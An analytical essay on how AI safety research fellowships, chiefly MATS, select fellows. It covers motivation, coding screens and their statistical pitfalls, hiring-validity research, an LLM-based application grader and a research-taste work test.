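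Motivation matters because a fellowship can't control what its alumni do next. A commenter who had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that their clearest effect on any participant was on someone who quit a job outside machine learning and went to OpenAI to make AI more capable. This is a single case, and the commenter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. Kidd's report that 80% of earlier alumni work on AI safety suggests that such cases are not the norm at MATS, though Habryka thinks that safety jobs at the leading AI companies can also do harm.

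MATS has some data on whether its admissions favor people who share its concerns. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score.

| Fifth of applicants | Mean score (out of 100) | Invited to a work test or interview | Ranked by a stream |
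|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Applicants with composite scores in the highest fifth were four times as likely to get a ranking as those in the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among Empirical applicants who had reached the streams. These estimates are close and their margins of error overlap, although MATS calls the difference a substantial drop in its written summary and concludes that the score does little once the streams take over. The streams evidently also favored people with high scores, even though the composite score has no term for concern about risk.

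This counts against the idea that selection ignores the subject altogether. It is weaker evidence about motivation, because an applicant can learn the expected order without caring about it. People who know the field's arguments may also have better research records.

Selecting for concern as well as skill would lower fellows' average skill by less than it might seem. Suppose MATS had uncorrelated measures of the two, each with a validity of 0.3. If it admitted the top 5.7% on skill alone, fellows would average 0.60 standard deviations above the applicant mean in skill and be no different from it in concern. Weighting the two equally would put fellows about 0.43 standard deviations above the mean in each. In a later discussion, a commenter who had argued for leaving the choice of fellows to mentors came to a similar view, reasoning that mentors may think only about finishing the current project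 and that MATS has enough applicants that it could choose more committed people without giving up much technical skill.

A good measure is hard to find. The same discussion began with a proposal to have applicants answer questions about AI risk without internet access, such as why training might lead a system to seek power. The commenter thought applicants could easily prepare for such questions, so Goodhart's law would apply to this test too.

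Mentors' existing ratings of fellows could test the claim of drift more directly. If Habryka is right, ratings for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission should have fallen relative to ratings for research execution, even when the same mentor rated fellows in several cohorts. MATS collects all of these ratings but has published only their combined average for each cohort. Separate averages for each category would help, though perhaps not much, because MATS found that mentors who rate a fellow highly in one category tend to do so in the others.

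### The pressure to have something to show

A mentor in the same thread worried less about whether fellows cared about existential risk than whether they wanted to understand intelligence deeply. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session were shallow, and argued that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from legible projects, whose value outsiders can quickly recognize.

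The mentor is almost certainly Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. The comment describes a 2017 internship with the AI researcher Owain Evans, who lists Ngo as a mentee for 2018. Ngo recalled spending those three months mostly sitting and thinking, with little to show for it except some blog posts, and believed this had helped him think more deeply afterward.

Pressure to show results begins before admission. According to The Cognitive Revolution, MATS applicants need some tangible research output in practice, although no rule requires it. The pressure continues during the program, which is too short for many projects. In *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, many fellows said that they often produced legible work only during the extension. A fellow who wants a result in ten weeks has good reason to choose a small question.

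Individual mentors can resist this. On his MATS website page, Ngo gives clarity of reasoning as his main criterion for choosing fellows, and in the thread he said he had looked for people who would be happy to think without producing much. But one applicant with no PhD or coding skills replied that mentors like this were incredibly hard to find, and that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. If Ngo is right about incentives, the number of papers fellows publish soon after the program should be a poor guide to whose work proves important years later.

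### How research fellowships shape the rest of the field

Clay's argument starts from a skills shortage. In a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of AI safety grew, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Yet Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

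According to Clay, this imbalance sustains itself. Research fellowships bring in most of the newcomers who stay, so organizations that need a manager or a policy specialist often hire someone a fellowship first chose for research. Because the fellowships are the field's best-known marks of success, ambitious newcomers compete for them instead of looking for other ways to help. Employers then treat a fellowship as evidence of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research, which gives the next applicants another reason to want one.

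Selecting first for research ability can exclude many people who are talented at policy. If the two abilities were unrelated, a program that admitted the top 5% of applicants by research ability would admit only 5% of the best policy applicants. Even with a correlation of 0.5, it would admit only about 36% of the top 1% by policy ability.

To illustrate the last step, Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and rose to manage other researchers. The other has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would see the second candidate as less committed, even if that candidate had done a lot of unpaid work for the cause.

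A commenter with long experience of hiring said they would choose the first candidate for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people, but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed and described teaching mathematics to nontechnical staff at one organization, all of whom dropped out. This is a serious reply for jobs in which the manager must judge research, but a weaker one for jobs in communications, operations or government relations.

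The same recruiter also supported part of Clay's case. The recruiter wrote that MATS alumni have an advantage because employers know the program and what doing well in it looks like. The recruiter had hired four people with less familiar backgrounds and thought someone else reading their CVs might have rejected two or three of them.

Programs have begun to respond. For autumn 2026, MATS added a Founding & Field-Building track and a Biosecurity track to a program that already covered policy and governance. Kidd has said he hopes AI safety can become "a much broader church" and that a PhD is not necessary. He also admits that the field's slow growth has made its programs and job market highly elite. The first cohort with the new tracks finished only on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the tracks bring in different people or just give researchers another way to apply.

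Operations fellowships may be harder to add. Commenters on Clay's post said that organizations hesitate to take on beginners in operations because their mistakes can damage the whole organization, whereas a failed research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. If so, such fellowships are scarce partly because the work is risky to give to beginners, and not only because the field prefers researchers.

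### Career changers and public servants

Complaints from mid-career people grew more detailed in 2026. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers. An established professional would have to quit a job and take a large pay cut for about three months of work, with no promise of a job afterward. The post recommends approaching people with strong records directly, inviting them to a short workshop and then funding those who decide to switch. It cites Praxis, an event whose organizers used competition results to find champion debaters and invited them without an application process.

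One commenter replied that the obstacles may be useful because they select for committed people. The commenter conceded that family responsibilities can stop even committed people, but still thought that filters for commitment were underrated. Habryka's worry about motivation supports this view. But willingness to give up a salary depends on savings and family circumstances as well as commitment, so this filter works best among people of similar age and wealth.

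Other accounts describe experience going unrecognized. Several people in AI safety had told a public health specialist with more than 20 years in the field, mostly in government, that former government employees were too rigid and bound by rules. The specialist answered that public health workers constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information.

In interviews for a 2026 article, 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters described similar misunderstandings. Some screening questions were about whether applicants had attended community events or taken part in known programs, which people from other fields could not have on their CVs. But recruiters had a reason for caution. One organization found that some candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious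 background did very well. That result supports testing people on the work itself more than trusting either kind of CV.

These interviews were mostly about jobs and did not use a representative sample, so they are weak evidence of how often fellowships reject good people for the wrong reasons. Summer 2026 data from MATS only weakly support the idea that past participation helps applicants win places. How many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted a ranking (AUC 0.53). The number of years predicted it somewhat better (AUC 0.60), although MATS describes both as near chance in its summary. A reference from an AI safety organization helped more than other kinds of reference.

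Programs and employers could test Clay's objection. If it is right, applicants with familiar programs or referees should be more likely to get in than others who do equally well on a blind work test. People from other backgrounds who narrowly miss a place, or who enter the field by another route, should later do about as well as those the fellowships chose. In jobs outside research, former research fellows should perform no better than outsiders with experience of the work. If they perform better, employers have good reason to prefer them.

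### What applicants pay to compete

One applicant to MATS's summer 2024 cohort recorded spending 31 hours on the application. The applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors, only three of whom then offered an interview, and had nine interviews in one week. In all, the applicant interviewed with 12 mentors, received offers from five and took another opportunity instead. The application was unusually successful, and most people spent less time. The applicant advised others to spend less time studying mentors' past papers and more time thinking of research ideas.

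MATS has since shortened its first form, but applicants still spend a lot of time in total. Even at one to two hours per applicant, applicants in the summer 2026 round spent a combined 17 to 35 hours filling out forms for each offer, before any work tests or interviews. People who apply to several programs or reapply after a rejection go through this process repeatedly.

Rejection also harms applicants in other ways. Of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026, seven felt they could no longer keep investing in the move into AI safety. Many candidates received little or no explanation for a rejection and could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described it badly or had met stronger competition. Without knowing which, an applicant cannot judge whether to study, rewrite the application or give up.

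*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends leaving the competition altogether. Its author began moving into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The author came to see this as practice at appearing competent, and thought it made little sense for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. The post instead recommends choosing a risk, finding people already working on it and offering them specific help for free. The author believes that someone who has already done useful work is more likely to get hired or funded than someone who starts with an application. The post gives the example of a volunteer who helped run a set of online resources for the field so competently that he was put in charge of them.

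Months of work are harder to fake than an application, so the advice partly answers Habryka's objection, but it makes exclusion worse. The post limits the advice to people with enough money to fall back on, and its author had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and accommodation. Commenters pointed out that people with children, student debt or no family support cannot work unpaid for long, and one commenter had seen people pressured to quit their jobs or studies to prove their commitment. Others suggested working on a project for a few hours a week alongside a paid job. When someone proposed that programs link to the post in their rejection emails, another commenter objected that applicants might think they were being refused funding and then asked to do the work for free.

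## Do coding screens find better researchers?

Several fellowships have used the same commercial test, CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment, to narrow their applicant pools. The test lets programs screen thousands of applications with little effort, but if high scorers don't go on to do better research, programs are rejecting good researchers for coding too slowly. MATS compared test scores with mentors' later ratings of the same people and found almost no relationship.

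### What candidates do in the test

Candidates get 90 minutes to work on one programming project with four levels. The sample task in CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) is a simple file hosting service. At level 1, the candidate writes functions that upload a file, look up its size and copy it. Level 2 adds a search for the ten largest files whose names start with given letters. At level 3, files can expire, so the earlier functions need versions that keep track of time. Level 4 adds a function that restores the storage to an earlier moment and recalculates when each file expires. Candidates who wrote tidy code early have less to rewrite later. A full solution takes about 110 to 160 lines.

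Software runs the code against a set of checks and gives partial credit for each check the code passes. According to CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment (ICA) rules*, scores run from 200 to 600, and only people who submit nothing get 200. Candidates can take the test twice in 180 days if a company invites them again.

CodeSignal designed the test for experienced software engineers. It leaves out complex algorithms, parallel computing and any library that doesn't come with the programming language, so candidates never train a model, design an experiment or interpret a result. CodeSignal's suggested times for the four levels total 90 to 165 minutes, so only someone at the fast end of every range would finish in time.

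In *Python & Fellowship Tests*, an applicant who took the test for both Anthropic's fellowship and Astra described preparing for a week, partly with mock tests from a language model, and still doing much worse than expected. They were fairly new to Python and could not code fast without making mistakes. An anonymous applicant reported on Glassdoor's *Anthropic Interview* page in September 2025 that Anthropic considered the CodeSignal result together with the application and references before choosing people for three more rounds.

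When programs share a test, one bad attempt can count against an applicant several times, but reusing a score can also save effort. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes sending MATS a score from an earlier application to Anthropic. Only a few MATS mentors asked for a coding test in that cohort, which was in summer 2024. Over the next three cohorts, the score became a regular part of the second stage, and the share of completed applications that included one rose from 57% to 71%.

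### Scores, admission and mentor ratings

MATS first noticed what it calls the "CodeSignal paradox" in its summer 2025 cohort. CodeSignal scores predicted who was admitted but not how highly mentors rated their performance. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* repeats the comparison for three cohorts that took the same version of the test. Performance is each fellow's average across the four mentor ratings, the same measure used in MATS's comparison of cohorts.

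| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to +0.16 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to +0.05 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.21 to +0.25 |

For the first two cohorts, "admitted" means the applicant passed the mentors' bar, which MATS uses as a stand-in for acceptance. For winter 2026, it means the applicant received an offer. The correlations compare how people rank on the two measures, not their exact scores. The intervals in the last column come from a standard formula and show how far chance alone could have moved each result.

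Admitted applicants tended to have higher scores, but reviewers could see the scores, so the AUCs partly measure how much reviewers relied on them. MATS also recorded a score of 0 for anyone it marked as having cheated. Rejecting those people would raise the AUCs even if coding skill had no effect on admission.

Each correlation with mentor ratings is imprecise. The combined correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.05. Among people MATS admitted, those with higher scores did not get noticeably better ratings, and a strong positive relationship is very unlikely.

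MATS describes the correlations with the four separate ratings as small and inconsistent. That is true of domain skill and research execution, where the strongest correlation was −0.12. But the correlation with commitment to the mission was negative all three times (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). The combined figure was about −0.25, which is stronger than chance would usually produce. Habryka might take this as support for his view that selecting for technical skill brings in people who care less about the risk. But the admissions process could produce this result even if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants.

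MATS counts the paradox among its most robust findings and advises dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight. Repeating the comparison makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from mentors rating only people who got in, which affects every cohort in the same way.

### Why admitted fellows give a distorted picture

Range restriction weakens a correlation when researchers can measure it only among people a program has already selected. If everyone in a group codes well, the small differences in their coding skill can't explain much about their work. Suppose coding scores correlate at +0.30 with performance among all applicants, and a program admits the top 5.7% by coding score alone. Among those admitted, the correlation drops to about +0.12. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* warns of severe range restriction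 in a similar comparison, in which CodeSignal scores correlated at +0.15 with results on a take-home exercise among 87 applicants.

In medicine, too, *A Critical Disconnect* (Burkhardt, Parekh et al., 2020) found that exam scores, grades and hospitals' rankings of applicants barely predicted how well emergency medicine trainees later performed. These trainees had all already come through a tough selection.

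Range restriction of this kind only moves a correlation toward zero, but admitting people on a sum of strengths can make it negative. Someone with a mediocre coding score gets in only by being very good at something else, while an excellent coder can get in with less strength elsewhere. Among the people admitted, the weaker coders therefore tend to be stronger in other ways, a distortion statisticians call collider bias.

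A worked example shows how large it can be. Suppose that:

Performance = 0.3 × coding + 0.6 × other strengths + noise

Coding and other strengths are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a variance of 0.55, which makes the total variance of performance 1. Among all applicants, coding has a correlation of +0.30 with performance. The program adds the two scores and admits the top 5.7%, so an applicant needs a total of about 2.24 to be admitted.

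An applicant with average coding, a score of 0, needs 2.24 in other strengths to be admitted, which gives an expected performance of 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. An applicant who codes two standard deviations above average needs only 0.24 in other strengths, which gives an expected performance of 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.24, or 0.74. Both barely get in, and the weaker coder will probably be the better fellow. Across everyone admitted, the correlation between coding and performance is about −0.14.

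Correlations like MATS's can appear even when the test is useful for choosing among all applicants, so MATS's data do not show that the test is useless for that purpose.

The example exaggerates the effect at MATS because it gives coding as much weight as everything else combined. With that much weight, the coding score would have an AUC of about 0.9 for admission, but MATS's three AUCs average 0.73. A program that admits the top 10% and gives other strengths slightly more than twice the weight of coding would be a closer match to MATS.

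| People in the data | Coding and performance | Coding and other strengths |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +0.30 | 0 |
| Top 5.7% on coding alone | +0.12 | 0 |
| Top 5.7% on coding plus other strengths | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| Top 10%, with less weight on coding | +0.09 | −0.61 |
| Top 5.7% on other strengths alone | +0.36 | 0 |

In the closer match, a true correlation of +0.30 shrinks to +0.09 but stays positive. MATS's combined figure is −0.09, and the upper end of its interval is only +0.05. Working backward from that figure with the same assumptions gives a best estimate of about 0.14 for the test's validity among all applicants, with a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.27. If the other strengths have a weight of 0.3 in performance instead of 0.6, the best estimate falls to about 0.02. The test is probably less predictive than the example assumed, but it may still have some value.

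The last column of the table may also explain the ratings for commitment. If mentors accept weaker coders who care a lot about AI risk, coding skill and commitment will be negatively correlated among fellows even if they are uncorrelated among applicants.

A regression by MATS provides better evidence against the test. If a program could measure everything that affected admission, it could compare fellows who were equally strong in other ways. In the worked example, that comparison recovers the true weight of 0.3 even among admitted fellows. MATS tried something similar in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which combines the CodeSignal score with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publications and research independence. The weight on CodeSignal was still small or negative.

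That result comes from regressions with only 55 to 67 fellows each, and MATS gives no margins of error for the individual weights. One of the reviewers' scores was for technical execution, which could make the weight on coding too low. The regressions also leave out interviews and answers to mentors' questions, so they don't fully remove the distortion.

### How much weight a weak test deserves

A test with some validity can still make selection worse if it gets too much weight. If coding has the estimated validity of 0.14 and other strengths still have 0.6, a program that ignores the coding test selects with a validity of 0.60. Giving the two equal weight lowers validity to (0.14 + 0.6) / √2, or 0.52, because good coders displace people who would have done better work. At the lighter weight that fits MATS's admissions, validity is again 0.60. Ideal weights would raise it only to 0.62.

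This supports MATS's advice for a reason that has little to do with the paradox. Reviewers may learn something from the test, but they would benefit only if they gave it very little weight, and it takes applicants' time. In winter 2026, the 924 people with a score spent up to 90 minutes each on the test, for a total of up to 1,386 hours, or about 12 hours per offer.

The argument is weaker for a program with no other easy way to make its first cut, since a validity of 0.14 is better than a lottery. But MATS already has a language model grade every applicant's materials, so a coding screen has to improve on those grades to be worth the trouble. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* covers 676 Empirical applicants from summer 2026 who had reached the streams and taken a custom CodeSignal test. Their scores predicted who got a ranking with an AUC of 0.61. Adding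 the scores to the composite raised its AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is evidence about which applicants streams wanted, not about who did good research.

### An experiment that would settle it

MATS could find out by admitting some people without regard to their coding scores. The simplest way is to give everyone the test and keep the results sealed until mentors have rated the fellows. In the worked example, admitting people on other strengths alone gives a correlation of +0.36 among fellows, slightly higher than the +0.30 among all applicants because the fellows differ less in everything else.

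With about 60 fellows, MATS would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that large, so one cohort might be enough. If the true validity is 0.14, MATS would need about 275 fellows, which would take a little over a year at three cohorts a year.

Sealing the scores wouldn't remove all of the distortion, because mentors would still see signs of coding skill in people's jobs and published code, and would admit weaker coders only if they had other strengths. Choosing a few fellows by lottery from everyone above a basic standard would give a less biased answer. Mentors who volunteer their time may not agree to that, and Kidd's view of selection as a service to mentors suggests that MATS wouldn't press them.

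MATS could also learn from its existing records. Of the 275 fellows with mentor ratings in the three cohorts, 77 had no CodeSignal score in the analysis. Some presumably worked on theory or policy, but if enough did empirical research for mentors who never asked for the test, MATS could check whether those mentors ended up with worse fellows. It could also calculate the correlation separately for streams that ignored the score and those that relied on it. If the admissions process is producing the negative correlations, they should be weaker in the streams that ignored the score.

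### What MATS did after its analysis

MATS kept using coding tests. For autumn 2026, the first cohort it selected after the analysis, it gave Empirical applicants an "applied AI assessment" and a test of research taste. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a session of about 90 minutes in which the applicant wrote evaluations for a language model's output, with help from a built-in AI assistant. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the scores posted on Reddit, but still won a place in the OpenAI safety team's stream.

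This applicant also had a published mathematics paper and an internship at a well-known technology company, so the streams had other evidence to consider. The case shows that a low score did not lead to automatic rejection, but one case can't show how much weight the new test carried. The 600-point scale and built-in assistant resemble CodeSignal's products, so MATS may have changed the test but kept the same supplier.

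MATS has moved toward tasks that look more like AI research, though its advice page still suggests practicing coding challenges for streams that use a code screen. Its winter 2027 coding assessment takes at least twice as long as the old test, so it needs to be more accurate to justify the extra hours. MATS hasn't shown that the new tests predict mentor ratings any better.

Other programs rely less on timed coding. The applicant who struggled with Anthropic's and Astra's tests also applied to LASR Labs, ERA and several others, which asked for essays about research papers. At Astra, the coding test comes before the work tests, so someone who codes slowly may never get to show their research ability.

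### Coding tests when AI writes the code

The fellows in MATS's comparison applied in 2024 and 2025. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI labs, so researchers have less need to write working code quickly themselves. Fellowship programs still ask for this skill. In September, the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) told its students that strong Python programming was the main technical requirement for Anthropic's fellowships.

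Fellowships have a good reason to keep asking for coding skill, because people who can't read code well can't tell when an AI system has made a mistake in it. The World Bank's Development Impact department, which hires research assistants, ran AI tools on one of its past coding tests. *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* reports that an assistant that couldn't run its own code did about as well as the median applicant. AI agents that could run the code and fix their errors scored between 77% and 81%. They lost marks mostly for skipping steps such as checking for outliers and missing values. An expert also found one agent's working script needlessly complicated.

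Someone who does well on a timed test without AI probably understands code well enough to notice such problems. But the test measures that understanding only indirectly, through speed. A slow, careful programmer might be better at checking an AI system's work than a fast one but would score lower.

The Industry Coding Assessment is also close to an ideal task for an AI agent, since the instructions are complete, the code is short and software checks the answer. To measure what applicants can do alone, fellowship programs therefore have to prevent them from using AI. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells job candidates to do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic says otherwise. MATS monitors applications for language model use and may disqualify people who break its rules.

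Bans are hard to enforce, and undetected cheating does more harm when admission is more competitive. Suppose that one applicant in 20 cheats, gets a top score and escapes detection. Cheaters then make up a quarter of those who pass if the screen passes the top 20%, and half if it passes the top 10%. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the 24 people flagged for misusing AI on the summer 2026 research-taste test averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 of those graded highest. The streams ranked only three of the 24. Anyone MATS failed to catch would have looked like an excellent applicant.

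Some employers let candidates use AI and look for tasks on which people can still add something. Tristan Hume, who leads performance engineering at Anthropic, designed a take-home test in which candidates speed up code for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 people completed it. The test helped Anthropic find people with little experience on paper, including several of its best engineers, who came straight from undergraduate study. But Hume recounts in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the four-hour limit. He made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result.

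Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Requiring candidates to beat Claude also seemed unwise, since people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem and might do best to let Claude do the work. The new test is a set of puzzles in an unusual, very limited programming language. Hume reports that early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, but regrets that the test no longer resembles the job. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the puzzles may no longer work as a test either.

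The realistic version of Hume's test found talented people without impressive CVs, but AI made it unusable. Fellowships that hope to find such people with a good enough test could face the same problem. If programs stop trusting tests, they will probably rely more on publications, references and past fellowships, which newcomers are less likely to have.

As a compromise, test companies now sell tests that give every candidate the same AI assistant. CodeSignal launched its version in May 2025 (CodeSignal, 2025). About a third of its customers adopted one that year, according to TechIntelPro's *CodeSignal Launches Agentic Coding Assessments for AI-Native Hiring*. The company has since added tests in which candidates direct AI agents. A shared assistant is fairer than a ban that only honest people obey, if nobody secretly uses a better one. The assistant also has to be good enough for the test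 to resemble real work. The autumn 2026 MATS applicant found the test's assistant "frustratingly stupid" and spent much of the time floundering.

The World Bank plans to ask candidates for the transcripts of their conversations with AI along with their code, and to grade how they used and corrected the AI. This comes closer to testing the judgment that researchers now need, but an expert has to read each submission, and a program with 2,000 applicants could do that for only a small share of them.

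## Do work tests and rubric scores find better researchers?

Coding screens take little time to run, but they cover only a small part of what a researcher does. Fellowships also use interviews, work tests and rubrics that turn a whole application into one score. These take more of applicants' or staff's time, so they are worth using only if they predict performance better than a coding test. Psychologists have studied similar methods in ordinary hiring for decades, and fellowships can use their results as a rough guide.

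### What research on hiring shows

The standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave a predictive validity of 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and is scored in the same way. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that such figures were considerably too high. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the old and new estimates.

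| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Level that nine settings in ten exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General reasoning test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A correction for range restriction inflated the old estimates. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test. The hired people's scores have only 60% of the original spread, so researchers multiply the correlation they observe by about 1.67 to estimate it for all applicants. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had hired by other means. Sackett and colleagues showed that the spread then usually shrinks by no more than a tenth, so the large correction makes the test look much better than it is.

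Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) dispute the new ranking in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. They object that it corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction alone. In a reply, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the objections are unrelated to their rule of making no correction when its size is unknown. However, structured interviews and work samples rank above unstructured interviews in both the 1998 and the revised figures.

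That difference is large enough to matter to a fellowship. At MATS's 5.7% acceptance rate, the revised validities imply that fellows chosen by structured interview would perform 0.84 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.66 for those chosen by work sample and 0.38 for those chosen by unstructured interview. A mentor who now has a free-ranging conversation with each applicant could roughly double the benefit by asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers.

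But the averages may not apply to fellowships. Sackett and colleagues caution that work samples suit people who already have the skills, and fellowships also admit people who will learn them during the program. Someone who does badly on a research-engineering task might still learn fast. General reasoning tests have a good record of predicting success in training, although nobody has rechecked that record for the same error. This gives MATS some reason for adding a 20-minute reasoning test in winter 2027, even though studies from this century found that such tests have a validity of only about 0.23 for ordinary job performance.

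### How well the composite score matches the streams' choices

MATS's composite score is a weighted sum of a language model's grades, with half the weight on research skills. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares it with the streams' decisions in summer 2026. The score's AUC for predicting whether a stream would rank an applicant was 0.82 among all 1,683 people who ticked the Empirical track, and 0.68 among the 791 who went on to apply to a stream.

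The lower figure is the fairer one. MATS used the composite to decide which applicants reached the streams, and only those applicants could be ranked, so the higher figure partly reflects that cutoff. Of the 1,536 people without a ranking, 892 never reached a stream. The two AUCs imply that a ranked applicant had a higher composite than one of these 892 about 93% of the time, which the cutoff almost guarantees. Only the comparison with the other 644 shows whether the streams' judgment agreed with the score.

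| Fifth of applicants by composite | Applicants | Applied to a stream | Ranked | Ranked, as a share of those who applied to a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The composite clearly helps distinguish the applicants the streams favor, but MATS's written account overstates how well. It describes the bottom 60% of applicants as having essentially no chance, yet 260 of them reached the streams, which ranked 22. It also gives the top tenth a 60% to 70% chance of being ranked, which is impossible. Even if all 97 ranked people in the highest fifth had been in the top tenth, under 58% of that tenth would have been ranked.

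MATS recommends a strict floor that would cut roughly the lowest-scoring third of applicants who reach the streams. In summer 2026 that third was almost exactly the 260 people from the bottom three fifths. A floor would have reduced the streams' reading by a third and removed 15% of the people they ranked. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how those 22 people would have performed, which can't be known from the rankings.

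A single score may also work poorly for streams that want different people. According to MATS, interpretability streams, which study the internal workings of AI models, emphasized mathematics and research skills, while oversight and control streams favored software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* suggests that the composite gives machine-learning engineering too much weight if the aim is to predict rankings. Using the five separate grades instead of the composite raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.71 among 480 applicants. However, a model with more inputs nearly always fits its own data better, and chance could explain the difference.

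MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* points out that when a stream ignores the composite, it may see something the rubric misses, or its ranking may be mostly noise.

### A language model as grader

The language model also recommended whether each stream should advance or reject the applicant, either strongly or with some doubt, and the streams could see its recommendation. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applicant-stream pairs. In 97.7% of the cases where a stream later ranked the applicant, the model had recommended advancing them.

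This is less impressive than it sounds because the model recommended advancing in 91% of all pairings. The same number of random recommendations would have caught about 91% of the rankings. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants the model recommended, barely more than the 2.8% they ranked overall. The strength of the recommendation was more useful, as streams ranked 5.9% of applicants with a strong recommendation and 2.1% of those with a weak one.

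MATS has stronger evidence for its claim that the model's rejections were accurate, since streams ranked only six of the 803 applicants the model would have rejected. But all six were in three streams. Jeff Alstott's stream ranked three of the 11 applicants the model would have rejected, compared with 22 of the 152 it would have advanced. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason to check each stream separately before letting the model reject anyone.

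Nobody has compared the model with human graders on the same applicants. In winter 2026, scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation predicted offers with an AUC of 0.72 among 951 people. But MATS warns that the applicant pools and outcomes differed too much to compare the results directly.

### The research-taste test

In summer 2026, many of MATS's Empirical streams asked applicants to take a test of research taste, meaning judgment about which problems are worth pursuing and how to pursue them. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS reports that among the 393 people who took the test, scores had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting whether someone was ranked, about the same as the composite's 0.62.

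| Grade on the test | People | Invited to a work test or interview | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 42% | 12% |

The flagged applicants lower the AUC because they scored as high as the top group, but streams ranked few of them. Excluding them would raise the AUC to about 0.66, by a rough calculation from the group averages.

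The test and the composite had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test was measuring something the composite didn't. That makes it a better candidate for a second filter than another measure of the skills the composite already covers. MATS found that adding the test score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67. The interval for the improvement runs from just below zero to 0.095, so the test probably helps predict rankings, though the data don't quite establish it.

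MATS proposes to shorten the test to one of its two parts. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts. By a standard formula, the whole test's reliability, meaning the expected correlation between two equally long versions, is about 0.78, compared with 0.64 for a single part. Dropping half the test would make each person's score noisier. But the first part alone predicted rankings as well as the total did, so the loss may not matter much, and applicants would save time.

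The same page has a less encouraging result for a writing test for policy and governance applicants. In its summary, MATS describes the scores as visibly higher for people the streams ranked, but in the table, the 16 ranked and 66 unranked applicants have the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5).

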